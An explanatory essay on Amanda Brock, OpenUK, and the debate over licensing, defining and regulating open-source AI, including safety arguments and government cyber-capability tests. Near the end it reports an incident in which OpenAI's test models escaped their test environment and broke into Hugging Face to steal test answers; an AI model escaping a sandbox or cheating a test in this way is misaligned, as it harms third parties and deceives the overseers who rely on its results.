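# Amanda Brock's case for open-source AI as head of OpenUK

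## Brock's career and what OpenUK is

Amanda Brock is a British technology lawyer and the chief executive of OpenUK, a non-profit industry body for people and companies in the United Kingdom that work with open-source software, open hardware and open data. Her central claim in technology policy is that AI should be opened up so that people outside the company that built a system can inspect, run and change it. She argues that this makes AI safer because more people can find its faults, stops a few large companies from dominating the market, and lets a country like Britain control technology that it would otherwise rent from abroad. In its *written evidence (LLM0115)* (2024) to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, OpenUK said that openness would put the technology into more hands, give people grounds to trust it, lead to better innovation, let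 new competitors in and "break lock-in", meaning customers' dependence on suppliers they cannot easily leave. By July 2026 Brock was addressing her case to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. In the introduction to OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), she wrote that Britain could take back control of its technological future only through open source and AI openness.

### Weights and licences

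A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights, which are adjusted repeatedly during training until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and train it further. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and has outsiders send requests to its own service, so it can monitor use, alter the model or cut off a customer.

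Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build the most capable models of their time, mostly sell closed models. Open-weight models are close behind in capability. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model ranked fourth for intelligence on the list that OpenUK cites. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* gives control (the user can audit the model, modify it and keep data private) and cost as users' main practical reasons to prefer open-weight models.

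The Open Source Initiative is the American non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition, which sets out what counts as open-source software. Copyright law normally forbids anyone to copy or alter another person's code without permission. An open-source licence gives everyone permission in advance to use, study, change and share the code. Two clauses of the definition forbid licences from excluding particular people or purposes. In return, almost all such licences require users to credit the author, and they disclaim the author's liability as far as the law allows. There are almost 100 standard licences, according to OpenUK's *Making the UK the Home of Open Source*, a paper that Brock wrote in March 2026, and a company that recognises one of them, unamended, can skip the legal review. The disadvantage for whoever releases the code is that competitors get it on the same terms as everyone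 else.

### From company lawyer to open-source advocate

Brock took law degrees at Glasgow, New York and Queen Mary in London. She worked as a solicitor for 25 years, 20 of them inside companies, according to *Amanda Brock*, her 2022 candidate statement for the Open Source Initiative's board. She had meant to become an entertainment lawyer. *'I had an epiphany'*, a profile in the British trade publication Computing, describes how she drifted into technology law after confusing IP (intellectual property) with IT, and then took the country's first course in internet law. She later worked for the retailer Dixons, which had an internet provider, Freeserve.

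In early 2008 Brock joined Canonical, the company that makes Ubuntu, a widely used version of the free operating system Linux, on a three-month contract. According to Computing, Canonical offered her a permanent job within six weeks, partly because she had learned how the hardware trade worked at Dixons. She stayed for five years as general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, and built its legal team. She told Bressers (2026), in *Sovereignty, policy, and OpenUK with Amanda Brock*, that the job was her real introduction to open source. She recalled that only about 60 lawyers in the world then worked in the field, and that they all knew one another. This is relevant to her later arguments, which rely heavily on the idea that few people understand how open source works in practice. So is the commercial problem she met at Canonical. She told Allen (2024), in *Making open source visible*, that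 the "holy grail" of open source had always been "making money out of something you have given away".

Brock began working with government in the same years. In her candidate statement, she says she belonged to a Cabinet Office advisory group on open source "circa 2010" and contributed to national policy. *Mapping the changing landscape of Free Software in the British Public Sector*, by the campaign group Free Software Foundation Europe, says the government set up an Open Source Advisory Panel in February 2011 under Graham Taylor of Open Forum Europe. The European Commission's *OSS Country Intelligence Report UK* traces G-Cloud, the system through which public bodies have bought online services since 2012, to work with an industry committee at the Cabinet Office. Brock's statement does not say whether her group was either of these, so her part in the 2012 policy is uncertain. Accounts also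 differ on how strongly that policy favoured open source. OpenUK told the Lords that Britain was the first country to put open source "first" in the public sector, whereas the European Commission describes a policy of giving open-source and proprietary software equal consideration.

Her current government role is easier to verify. The Cabinet Office's *Open Standards Board* page lists her among the volunteers who decide which file formats and technical standards government should adopt, alongside people from Amazon, Google and Cloudflare. Since 2012 she has been the European representative of the Open Invention Network, whose members agree not to use their patents against Linux.

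According to OpenUK (2024), Brock joined the organisation in 2019. In 2022 Oxford University Press published *Open Source: Law, Policy and Practice*, which she edited, with contributions from about 20 specialists. She joined the board of the Open Source Initiative in April 2022, and her term ended in July 2023, according to its *Seat type* listing. At its meeting on 21 July, the board accepted her resignation and voted unanimously to leave the seat empty until the next elections. The minutes do not include a reason for her departure (Open Source Initiative, 2023).

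Her election campaign had already raised the question of whom she speaks for. The Open Source Initiative reserves some board seats for its affiliated organisations, which then included OpenUK, and others for candidates elected by individual members. Brock stood for an individual seat while a fellow director of OpenUK stood for an affiliate one. A voter asked in the public comments whether she would side with the voters or with OpenUK if the two disagreed. Brock answered that she knew of no conflict and that directors must act in the best interests of the organisation whose board they sit on. She described the duty correctly, but the voter objected that her answer did not help, because people in open source disagree about what those interests are.

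### What OpenUK does

Stuart Mackintosh, who had chaired an earlier trade group called the Open Source Consortium, founded OpenUK in February 2018, before Brock was involved, though Computing credits her with founding it. It is a company limited by guarantee, a common form for British non-profits, which means it has no shareholders and its members promise to pay a fixed sum if it fails. Brock described it to Bressers as a new model of industry body that brings together the people who work in open source in a single country and then tries to give them a voice in policy. A group of lawyers responds to proposed legislation, and other staff and volunteers work on research, training and events.

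OpenUK's main event is State of Open Con, a conference that began in London in 2023 with about 800 attendees and 130 speakers. At the second, in February 2024, OpenUK set aside a room where officials from the Home Office and other departments could consult open-source developers. A few weeks earlier, it had held a meeting in the House of Commons at which more than 40 people spoke. In 2026 it replaced the London conference with smaller events around the country, and it plans to hold a conference for 1,000 people in London in 2027.

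OpenUK's research output grew quickly under Brock, who counted four reports in 2023, on the economics of open source, on AI and on skills. The reports combine surveys, interviews, case studies and counts of activity on GitHub, the website where most open-source developers store and share code. OpenUK uses much of this work to draw attention to a workforce that is easy to overlook. British open-source engineers tend to work from home for companies based elsewhere, often in California, so they don't appear in lists of local firms. Brock calls them the crew of "the submarine under the digital economy". OpenUK told the Lords that Britain had 3.2 million GitHub accounts, or 4.5% of the population, more per head than any other country. The claim that Britain leads Europe in open source rests largely on figures like these, though accounts are a loose measure of developers because people can open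 one and never contribute code.

OpenUK also advises public bodies. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder, commissioned it to recommend ways to sustain open-source software, and Brock has held an advisory role in UKRI's programme for digital research infrastructure. One recommendation is a national foundation to hold British open-source projects. Richard Gunn, a programme director at UKRI, told BetaNews (*OpenUK and UKRI collaborate on sustainable open source software*) that the recommendations showed "exciting opportunities" for the country to lead.

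Brock also runs OpenHQ, which OpenUK's *Amanda Brock* profile describes as the "international sister company". She admitted to Bressers that many people had not yet heard of it. The two organisations together published the July 2026 report and run an annual survey on the value of open source, which took answers from outside Britain for the first time in 2026.

### Sponsors and the complaint about policy capture

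OpenUK's budget comes from companies, charitable funders and the public sector, according to its funding page. General sponsors pay every year and provide the base funding. Other sponsors pay for a particular project or for the conference, and some partners provide rooms or technical help. The latest list of general sponsors, from July 2026, accompanies Saini's *Security and Vendor response* (2026), a chapter of the AI openness report. The six sponsors listed are Arm, GitHub, Google, Linaro, Microsoft and Red Hat. Microsoft owns GitHub, and IBM owns Red Hat. Google is a frontier lab that sells closed models.

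Some sponsors' employees have also sat on the board. In 2024 OpenUK's board page listed Andrew Wafaa, the head of Arm's open-source office, as chair. Digitalisation World's *OpenUK strengthens world leading Board with six new appointments* had reported that Wafaa was joining the board along with Martin Woodward, a vice president at GitHub.

In the March 2026 paper, Brock complained that open source suffers from "policy capture", by which she means that groups with money shape the rules in their own interest. Volunteers and small projects cannot afford lobbyists. Foundations and large companies can, but the people they send speak for their employers. Brock wrote that think tanks with no background in the subject have taken large sums to write about it, often from a single company with an interest in the result, and she warned readers to be sceptical of much of the recent work. She said one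 think tank had twice withdrawn an invitation to her after realising that her account of open source would not match the position it was paid to take. She sees the motive as financial, because one policy decision can win or lose a technology company billions of dollars.

Brock names neither the think tank nor any of the reports, so outsiders can't check any of the cases. The general pattern is plausible, and OpenUK gives a more specific example in its July 2026 report. It attributes part of the success of Meta's Llama models to heavy spending on marketing and policy, including reports commissioned from tech policy organisations. OpenUK was itself involved, as Meta's partner at the launch of Llama 2 in 2023.

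Brock answers the objection that OpenUK also takes Big Tech's money by saying that it has many funders, that they pay for its work in general rather than for any one project, and that only its research team and advisers direct its reports. This is a real safeguard against the abuse she describes, because a company that pays a sixth of a general budget has much less influence over a given report than one that pays for the whole report. However, the funding page also provides for sponsors of specific projects, and OpenUK says it writes commissioned reports for third parties. Having more sponsors also doesn't help if they all want the same thing. All six build on open-source software, and a company need not dictate to an organisation whose message already suits it. OpenUK has its own stake as well, because it is helping to design the national foundation proposed in the same paper that complains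 of capture.

The best evidence of OpenUK's independence is what it has published about its sponsors. In one report, its research manager, Karan Saini, examined the services that companies now sell to repair security flaws that AI has found in open-source software. One of these, Lightwell, from IBM and the OpenUK sponsor Red Hat, supplies tested fixes to paying subscribers. Saini credits Red Hat with promising to send its fixes back to the original projects, but objects that such schemes repair shared software "first for the organisations that can pay for it". Saini adds that no vendor publishes how long the public waits for a fix after subscribers receive it. In her introduction to the report, which thanks Google and Microsoft among its sponsors, Brock calls today's largest models "bloated" and their prices unsustainable.

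## What Brock counts as open source AI

Brock's only test for open source is whether the licence meets the Open Source Definition, so publishing the code is not enough. Two of the definition's ten conditions settle most arguments about AI. Point 5 bans licences from excluding people or groups, and point 6 bans them from excluding fields of use, such as business or genetic research. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) gives the main aim of point 6 as stopping "license traps" that keep commercial users out. Under point 5, a licence may remind users of American export controls but may not make them part of its own terms.

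Brock insists on this for a practical reason. A developer who builds on open-source code and shares the result can pass on the same permissions, so the next developer can build on it without asking anyone. A restriction introduced early affects everyone who builds on the code later.

### The Llama 2 licence

Meta released its language model Llama 2 on 18 July 2023. Anyone who accepted the licence could download the weights and use them free of charge, including for commercial purposes. Three terms of the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* conflict with the definition.

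A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate licence, which Meta could refuse at its sole discretion. This fails point 5 because it shuts out a group of users, the largest technology companies.

The licence also bans using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model, except models derived from Llama 2. This fails point 6, because building a rival model is a field of use. The ban covers distillation, a common technique in which developers train a new model on an existing model's answers. In its July 2026 report, OpenUK says the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled existing models, including Llama 2, to make its R1 model, and calls this "a classic example of open source at work". If DeepSeek did distil Llama 2, it did something the licence forbids.

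Finally, users must follow an acceptable use policy that prohibits many activities, including weapons development, fraud and operating critical infrastructure. This also fails point 6. The Open Source Initiative objects in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* that nobody can know in advance which uses will turn out to be valuable. Linux ended up in medical devices and rockets because its licence did not restrict the field of use. The Initiative considers even a duty to obey the law a problem, because laws differ between countries and some are unjust.

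Brock usually stresses the user threshold, but she describes it inaccurately. She told Saran (2023), in *Risks of opening up AI*, that Llama 2 was not open source because of "a restriction on the number of users you can have". Tessl's *How DeepSeek leveraged Qwen and Llama to build its model in $5M* (2026), which accompanies a podcast interview with her, also presents the clause as one that companies trigger by growing. In fact, the threshold applies only to user numbers in the calendar month before Llama 2's release. A start-up that passed 700 million users two years later would keep its rights, though the clause still fails point 5.

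### Why OpenUK supported the release

In a statement of support published on the day of the launch, OpenUK (2023) acknowledged that the licence would not meet the Open Source Definition and that nobody should officially describe Llama 2 as open source. It used the term "open innovation" instead. Brock called the decision to support Meta "a no-brainer" and said the board had backed it unanimously.

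Brock gave several reasons for supporting the new Llama release. OpenUK's remit covers open technology in general, so it could support a release that a purely open-source body could not. Training a large language model cost so much that outside developers had no model of their own to build on. Many were already experimenting with a leaked copy of the first Llama, and the new licence gave them legal certainty. She also played down the licence's threshold of 700 million users, which she calculated was about 13.5% of everyone online.

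Brock saw the release as a first step. In her column for TheArticle, *For AI, Meta’s release of Llama 2 is a game changer*, she wrote that people now needed "access to the recipe and the data on which it is trained". But she told Saran that large language models were unlikely to become completely open source, because their owners all expected regulation. According to OpenUK's 2026 report, the models from Meta's new superintelligence lab have so far been closed, and Chinese companies have taken the lead in releasing weights.

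The Initiative also welcomed the wider access to Llama 2 but objected to Meta calling the model open source. It accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions" and asked the company to correct the mistake.

OpenUK gave the House of Lords a different account of what Meta had called the model, stating in written evidence that Meta's website "clearly states that Llama 2 is open innovation" and did not claim that it was open source. Yet the launch announcement on Meta's AI website (Meta, 2023) calls Llama 2 "the next generation of our open source large language model" and says the company is "ready to open source" it. The announcement also uses the phrase "open innovation", but for the approach that Meta's supporters believe in. OpenUK cited Meta's Llama product page, not this announcement, and may have described that page correctly, but it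 was wrong about the website as a whole. Members of the Lords who relied on its evidence would have thought that Meta made the same distinction between open innovation and open source as OpenUK did. OpenUK's 2026 report is closer to the Initiative's account. It says that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, announced Llama 2 on Facebook as open source, and that "a battle began" with the open-source community.

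### Brock's criticism of open washing

Open washing means calling something open source when its licence restricts who may use it or for what. In her 2023 column, Brock criticised people who "(incorrectly) shout about Llama 2 being 'open source'", but did not mention that Meta was one of them. According to OpenUK's *ITPro reports on Llama 3 model* (2025), she praised Meta's "direction of openness" but said Llama 3 was not "100% open source".

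By May 2025 she was criticising Meta directly. The company had sponsored a study by the Linux Foundation, a large American open-source organisation, which found that organisations using closed models could expect to spend about three and a half times as much on software. Meta promoted the study as evidence of what "open source AI models, like Llama" were doing for the economy. In ITPro's *Meta faces new ‘open washing’ accusations with AI whitepaper*, Brock replied that Llama was not open source by any definition, though she called the models a "step in the right direction". She argued that open washing had become a problem for society, because the European Union (EU) exempts open-source AI from some legal duties. A company that uses the term too loosely could claim exemptions meant for others.

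Her view of the licence has therefore stayed the same since 2023, but she has become more willing to blame Meta. She has also begun to argue that the restrictions hurt Meta itself. In the Tessl interview, she suggested that the company was retreating from openness because the lack of a true open-source licence had kept it from building a community. The evidence for this is mixed. The July 2025 list of the European Open Source AI Index includes more than a dozen models that other developers built on versions of Llama, so the licence did not stop developers from using Llama, though it may have discouraged them from improving Llama itself.

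### Shades of openness

In its evidence to the Lords, OpenUK argued that regulators tend to contrast open software with closed, while open-source developers contrast open source with proprietary. Developers consider a program proprietary if its licence is restrictive, even when its code is published. They would therefore class Llama 2 as proprietary, although regulators would call it open. OpenUK contrasted Llama 2 with Falcon, a model from the United Arab Emirates whose licence, Apache 2.0, meets the Open Source Definition.

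OpenUK concluded that the law should recognise several "shades of open". It wrote that regulating everything labelled "open source" in the same way would be like applying identical law to a lorry, a car and a bicycle because all three are vehicles. It suggested that liability and the benefits a developer receives might both vary with how open the release is.

Regulators who accepted this would first ask what the developer had released and on what terms. They could reserve the full open-source exemption for releases that anyone may use for any purpose, and give a smaller concession to a company like Meta, which shares weights but keeps commercial control. OpenUK warned that such control can last, because a company that restricts commercial use may end up governing a whole market of products built on its model. It added that companies benefit commercially from blurred definitions.

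One weakness of the vehicle comparison is that lorries face stricter rules than bicycles mainly because they can do more damage, whereas a licence shows how much control the developer keeps. A very capable model under a true open-source licence would count as a bicycle on OpenUK's scale, however much harm it could do. Shades of openness are therefore a better guide for competition policy than for safety rules, which would also need a measure of capability. OpenUK itself admitted that even experts have no agreed names for the shades.

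### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative tried to supply one agreed name by publishing the Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, after what its *Release of the Industry’s First Open Source AI Definition* (2024) describes as a year-long community process. Under the definition, everyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must release the weights and the complete code for training and running the model. It must also describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system", but need not release the data itself. The explanation in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* is that training data is not equivalent to source code, because people don't necessarily use it when they modify a trained model.

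Brock, speaking for herself and not for OpenUK, opposed the project to define open source AI. She told Gall (2024), in *The Open Source AI Definition*, that AI is a shifting market, like "mobile" or "cloud", and that nobody had needed to define open-source versions of those. She also argued that software and data are different kinds of intellectual property, so one definition should not combine their licences. Tracy Hinds, who chaired the Open Source Initiative, replied that an AI system is neither software nor data and needs its own treatment. When Hinds said that the definition would evolve, Brock answered that lawmakers would see a changing definition as a risk.

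Other critics thought the definition required too little. The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American non-profit that defends users' rights over software, argued that the Initiative had acted too early and had fitted its rules to existing systems. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, also rejects the new one. In FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025), he said that most AI companies had not accepted the Initiative's authority. Brock said in the same article that the new definition had encouraged others to invent their own, including one in a report that Meta sponsored. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* disputes this kind of criticism, pointing out that Meta was misusing the term before the AI definition existed.

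OpenUK's July 2026 report concludes that the definition did not win support. It counts only 25 organisations and 170 individuals as endorsers, many of whom helped write the definition and few of whom are developers. Five models have passed the Initiative's validation. A separate group, the Open Weights Alliance, responded in 2025 with a looser definition that guarantees only the freedoms to use and share.

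The small number of passing models is weak evidence that the standard has failed, because a strict standard is meant to exclude most candidates. The Open Source Initiative lists Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 as passing, and Llama 2 among those that lack required components. It says Falcon, OpenUK's example of true open source, would pass only if its licence changed. The lack of acceptance among companies and governments matters more. In a 2026 paper, ministers from the G7 group of rich democracies wrote that the meaning of open-source AI "remains disputed". *Open source in the AI age* (2026) reports that the Initiative had contributed to the ministers' paper.

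### Scoring the components

Brock would rather "disaggregate" an AI system, judging its software, weights, data and other parts separately. For example, according to OpenUK, DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence, but did not share the training data. In FOSS Force's *From Brussels to Bengaluru* (2025), Brock compared this approach to a list of ingredients and noted that careful customers were starting to ask for a "bill of materials" for AI.

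OpenUK's 2026 report recommends three existing schemes, which measure different things. One, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), scores companies' disclosure on 100 indicators. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 41. IBM scored 95, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, but part of the drop came from Stanford making several indicators harder. Companies that release weights scored higher on average than those that don't, but a company can publish its weights and still reveal little about how it made them. Anthropic, which sells closed models, ranked above Meta.

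The European Open Source AI Index, based at Radboud University in the Netherlands, is closer to what Brock wants. It rates each model as open, partially open or closed on 14 criteria, including training data, weights, code, documentation and licences. YuLan-Mini, from a Chinese university, is first in the index's August 2026 ranking, followed by the Swiss model Apertus, BLOOMZ and OLMo 3. Llama 2 was near the bottom of the July 2025 list, well below DeepSeek's R1.

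The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework assesses how complete a release is and how openly each part is licensed. The foundation has also written a single licence covering models, data and weights, which the chipmaker Nvidia now uses for several model families. In a newer index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025), OLMo scored highest, at 89, and no model received full marks.

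The argument for measuring openness by degree is that a yes-or-no test hides most of these differences. R1 fails the Initiative's AI definition just as a fully closed model does, though users can download, run and alter R1. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* adds that many developers share models under licences that ban certain harmful uses, and that this may still be a meaningful form of openness. Scores can also cover new components, such as the software that lets a model act as an agent, without reopening an argument over the whole definition.

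The case for one firm definition is that people need to know what they can do with a model before they build on it. Mark Surman, the head of the Mozilla Foundation, argued in The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta’s beef with the open-source AI community* that a loose definition encourages open washing, while a watertight one would give developers confidence to use and change a model. Openness scores also let companies advertise whichever index rates them best. Even OpenUK is inconsistent in its language. Brock said in 2025 that it avoids the term "open source AI" wherever possible, but its 2026 report has the heading "China now leads open source AI" and includes Moonshot's Kimi models there, although it notes that Kimi K2.6 has a modified licence.

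Brock combines the two approaches. She wants the openness of a whole system judged by degree and each part judged by a firm test, usually whether the Initiative has approved its licence. The European index uses the same test for its licence criterion, so even a system of degrees depends on a fixed definition. Her approach works well for a customer choosing a model, who can decide which parts matter. It is less useful to a regulator who must decide whether R1 qualifies for a legal exemption, because a list of open and closed parts does not establish how many must be open.

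## The argument that openness makes AI safer

Brock made her safety case on three occasions in 2023. The first was her July column on Llama 2. The second was a talk at the AI Fringe, a series of public events that ran alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit in early November, and the third was OpenUK's evidence to the Lords later that month. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

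1. Outsiders can look inside an open system, see why it failed and repair it.
2. A large community finds and fixes faults faster than one company can.
3. Open models keep society from depending on one company's model, whose failure would affect everyone at once.
4. Bad actors get hold of new technology whether or not its developers share it.
5. The risks of open models are therefore "largely the same as for closed systems".
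6. The law should therefore govern what people do with AI, with few rules for the technology itself.

The argument depends most on the claim that open and closed models carry similar risks. If open models are much more dangerous, Brock would have to show that their benefits outweigh the extra danger. A law that applied only after someone misused them might also come too late.

### The locked bonnet

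In TheArticle, Brock compared a closed model to a car with a locked bonnet. When the car breaks down, the owner can't see why and no local garage can fix it, so everyone depends on whoever holds the key. For Britain, she wrote, the key holder was a technology company in another country, and outsiders could not know whether it included bad actors.

The main objection is that people can't read a model's weights as they read source code. Programmers write source code in statements that other programmers understand, so a reviewer can often find the line that causes a fault. Training produces a model's weights, and inspecting them does not reveal why the model gave a wrong answer or what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. Even the model's developers can't fully explain how it works. Brock partly answers this objection by asking, in the same column, for the training data and the "recipe", which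 would both help outsiders trace where a behaviour came from.

Weights are still very useful to researchers, who can use them to record a model's internal activity while it answers, change part of the network and watch the effect, or retrain a copy to see which behaviours survive. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that some safety research requires weights, including part of its own Model Transparency team's work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to Chinese open-weight models would be a "big problem for doing research". Closed developers could lend their weights to selected researchers, but the developers would then decide who gets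 to examine their models.

The garage part of the analogy is more accurate, since anyone with the weights can retrain the model. But retraining can also remove a model's safeguards, just as a garage that can repair brakes can also remove them.

### Many eyes

OpenUK told the Lords that open source lets people respond better to security flaws because "many eyes make bugs shallow", a version of an old saying among open-source developers. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, anyone can write a fix. The project's maintainers add it to the official version, and users install the update.

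OpenUK's example was a serious flaw found in 2021 in Log4j, a widely used open-source component. OpenUK blamed makers of proprietary software who had not disclosed that they used Log4j and then failed to fix the flaw. That is a good argument for disclosure. But the flaw had been in public code since 2013, so the case also shows that a problem can go unnoticed for years even when anyone can read the code.

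Few people are qualified to inspect a language model. In her column, Brock quoted an estimate by Vishal Sikka, founder of the AI company Vianai Systems, that fewer than 50,000 people in the world could correctly explain how ChatGPT works. She reasonably took this as a reason to give more people a model to learn on.

Fixing a model is also harder than fixing a program. Bad behaviour rarely comes from one faulty line, so the developer usually has to retrain the model and publish a new version, and anyone who prefers the old version can keep it. The "many eyes" argument is therefore much stronger for improving reliability than for preventing misuse. Users want repairs for faults that harm them, such as bias or factual errors, but people who want a model's help with a cyberattack have no reason to update.

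### Depending on one company

At the AI Fringe, Brock argued that open models reduce the risk that over-dependence on one company's model will cause a systemic failure. The objections about misuse do not affect this point. According to AISI, another benefit is that providers cannot change or withdraw an open-weight model that people already use. Anthropic's customers had no such protection in June 2026, when American export controls led the company to withdraw two models worldwide.

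Openness protects users from a supplier who cuts them off, but it doesn't guarantee variety, and a popular open model can also create a shared weakness. In its 2026 report, OpenUK counts more than 200,000 versions derived from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models, and a hidden flaw in an original could survive in many of them.

### The bomb template

In her column, Brock also responded to the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who had compared open-sourcing AI to handing out "a template to build a bomb". Brock wrote that Hall seemed never to have looked at the internet, where any search for such a template brings up results at once, and asked whether we should get rid of search engines too.

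Brock's comparison with search engines is a good reply to anyone who thinks a model is dangerous just because it repeats published information. At the AI Fringe, Peter Cihon, a policy manager at GitHub, proposed the more exact test of "marginal risk", the danger that making a model openly available adds to what people could already do. A search engine finds documents and leaves the user to understand and apply them. A capable model can also answer follow-up questions and correct mistakes, and by 2026 models could carry out many steps of a cyberattack themselves, so the comparison suits the open models of that year much less well than it suited Llama 2. A search company can also remove a page from its results, but nobody can recall model weights that people have downloaded.

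At the Bletchley Park summit, Hall compared the case for open source to saying that anyone can have a gun, but added that a ban would give all the power to the big companies. She said the discussions she attended had reached no real consensus.

Another participant, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, now questioned whether "the paradigm for open source can continue" for large models, although he had learned computer science with the help of free operating systems such as Linux. According to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, he was concerned that the models' behaviour was so uncertain and that anyone might misuse them. China's vice minister of technology, Wu Zhaohui, by contrast, called for AI to be available to the public on open-source terms. ITPro judged that Brock's case for open collaboration had not prevailed at the summit.

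OpenUK argued that bad actors get the technology anyway, citing the first Llama model, which leaked within a week of Meta sharing it with researchers under a restricted licence. The leak shows how hard it is to protect weights after a company has shared them with many outsiders, but it is weak evidence about models whose weights never leave the developer's systems. The law firm Mishcon de Reya takes a middle position in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). It argues that keeping weights closed makes misuse harder for less skilled attackers but does little against anyone who can pay for a training run or steal a model, so closed weights may delay misuse without changing the long-term outcome.

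### Tests of open and closed models

AISI has measured how long keeping models closed delays wider access to AI capabilities in one field, cyberattacks. In July 2026 it published tests of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for technically trained beginners to problems for security experts. The models also attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and AISI averaged each model's results over ten runs.

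GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated network, it matched a closed model from just under seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months between open and closed models. At advertised prices, one full attempt on the network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open.

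In the same month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights were public. On the same network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so six and seven times. In a separate test on 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on 20 flaws on average. Moonshot has since published the weights, according to TechInformed. With 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), the model is far too large for an ordinary computer.

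The simulated network had no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might still fail against a well-protected company. AISI also did little to get the best performance from the open models, and it warns that its results apply only to cyber skills. Even so, the tests undermine the search-engine comparison, because these models carry out attacks as well as describe them.

They also weaken OpenUK's claim that the risks are "largely the same". The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and AISI says the safeguards on the other two open models were barely an obstacle. The best closed models were more capable, but their developers could watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model.

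Closed models' safeguards are far from perfect, which supports Brock's case. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that skilled attackers could get past safeguards about half the time, given ten attempts. But if the developer of a closed model discovers such an attack, it can block it for every user. According to a summary by the research institute IISD, the next full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), concluded that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models.

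The 2026 edition also covers specialised AI tools for biology. The think tank BISI reports in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary with the same title, that 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Only 3% of 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards. Since so few tools have safeguards, a policy aimed only at open ones would miss much of the problem.

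### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing open models. OpenUK used the break-in as evidence for openness in a report published a week after Hugging Face disclosed it. The report cites Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, who said that defenders were limited because the attacking model was closed and they could not access it. It also cites his view that open models were becoming more secure than closed ones.

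The companies' own statements support only part of this. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder using frontier models through commercial services. The requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so the stolen passwords and keys in the log never left its systems. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

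An open-weight model therefore helped the defenders. But Hugging Face needed only a capable model that would read the log, not access to the attacking model, which it had not yet identified. Closed developers can meet that need by giving verified defenders a less restricted service, and OpenAI (2026) later added Hugging Face to a programme of this kind. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its advice does support Brock, though. It told defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, since a company can't wait for a supplier's approval during an emergency.

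OpenAI disclosed in its statement that its own closed models had caused the break-in. It had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype could exploit software, with their usual refusals reduced. The models found an unknown flaw in the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Keeping the weights private did not prevent this. OpenAI also noted that the models had broken in without seeing any source code, which supports the open-source view that keeping code secret gives little protection.

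After the incident, however, OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and cut off its own researchers' access, which nobody could have done if the model's weights had already been public.

### Laws on use and tests before release

OpenUK told the Lords that language models, like other technologies, were subject to "the law of the use case". A bank that uses a model must obey banking rules, for example, and fraud is illegal with or without AI. OpenUK thought a small amount of AI-specific regulation would be enough, perhaps as a code of conduct. It warned that only a few companies would be able to comply with complex rules.

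In her 2023 column, Brock wrote that transparency, "along with compliance with the Acceptable Use Policy", would enable public trust in Llama 2, and she called the policy a critical factor in the model's release. But the policy is one of the terms that keep Llama 2 from being open source. If Llama 2 had been as open as Brock wanted, it would not have had the policy, which was one of her two grounds for trusting it.

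She could resolve this by leaving the licence unrestricted and having the law ban harmful uses, which fits OpenUK's evidence that "laws trump licences". Little would be lost, since a fraudster is unlikely to obey a licence. But only the law would then restrict harmful uses, and the authorities can only punish people they can identify and reach. Someone who runs downloaded weights on a private machine leaves no record with the developer, and may live in a country that won't prosecute. Even certain punishment would be little help after a harm as large as a pandemic.

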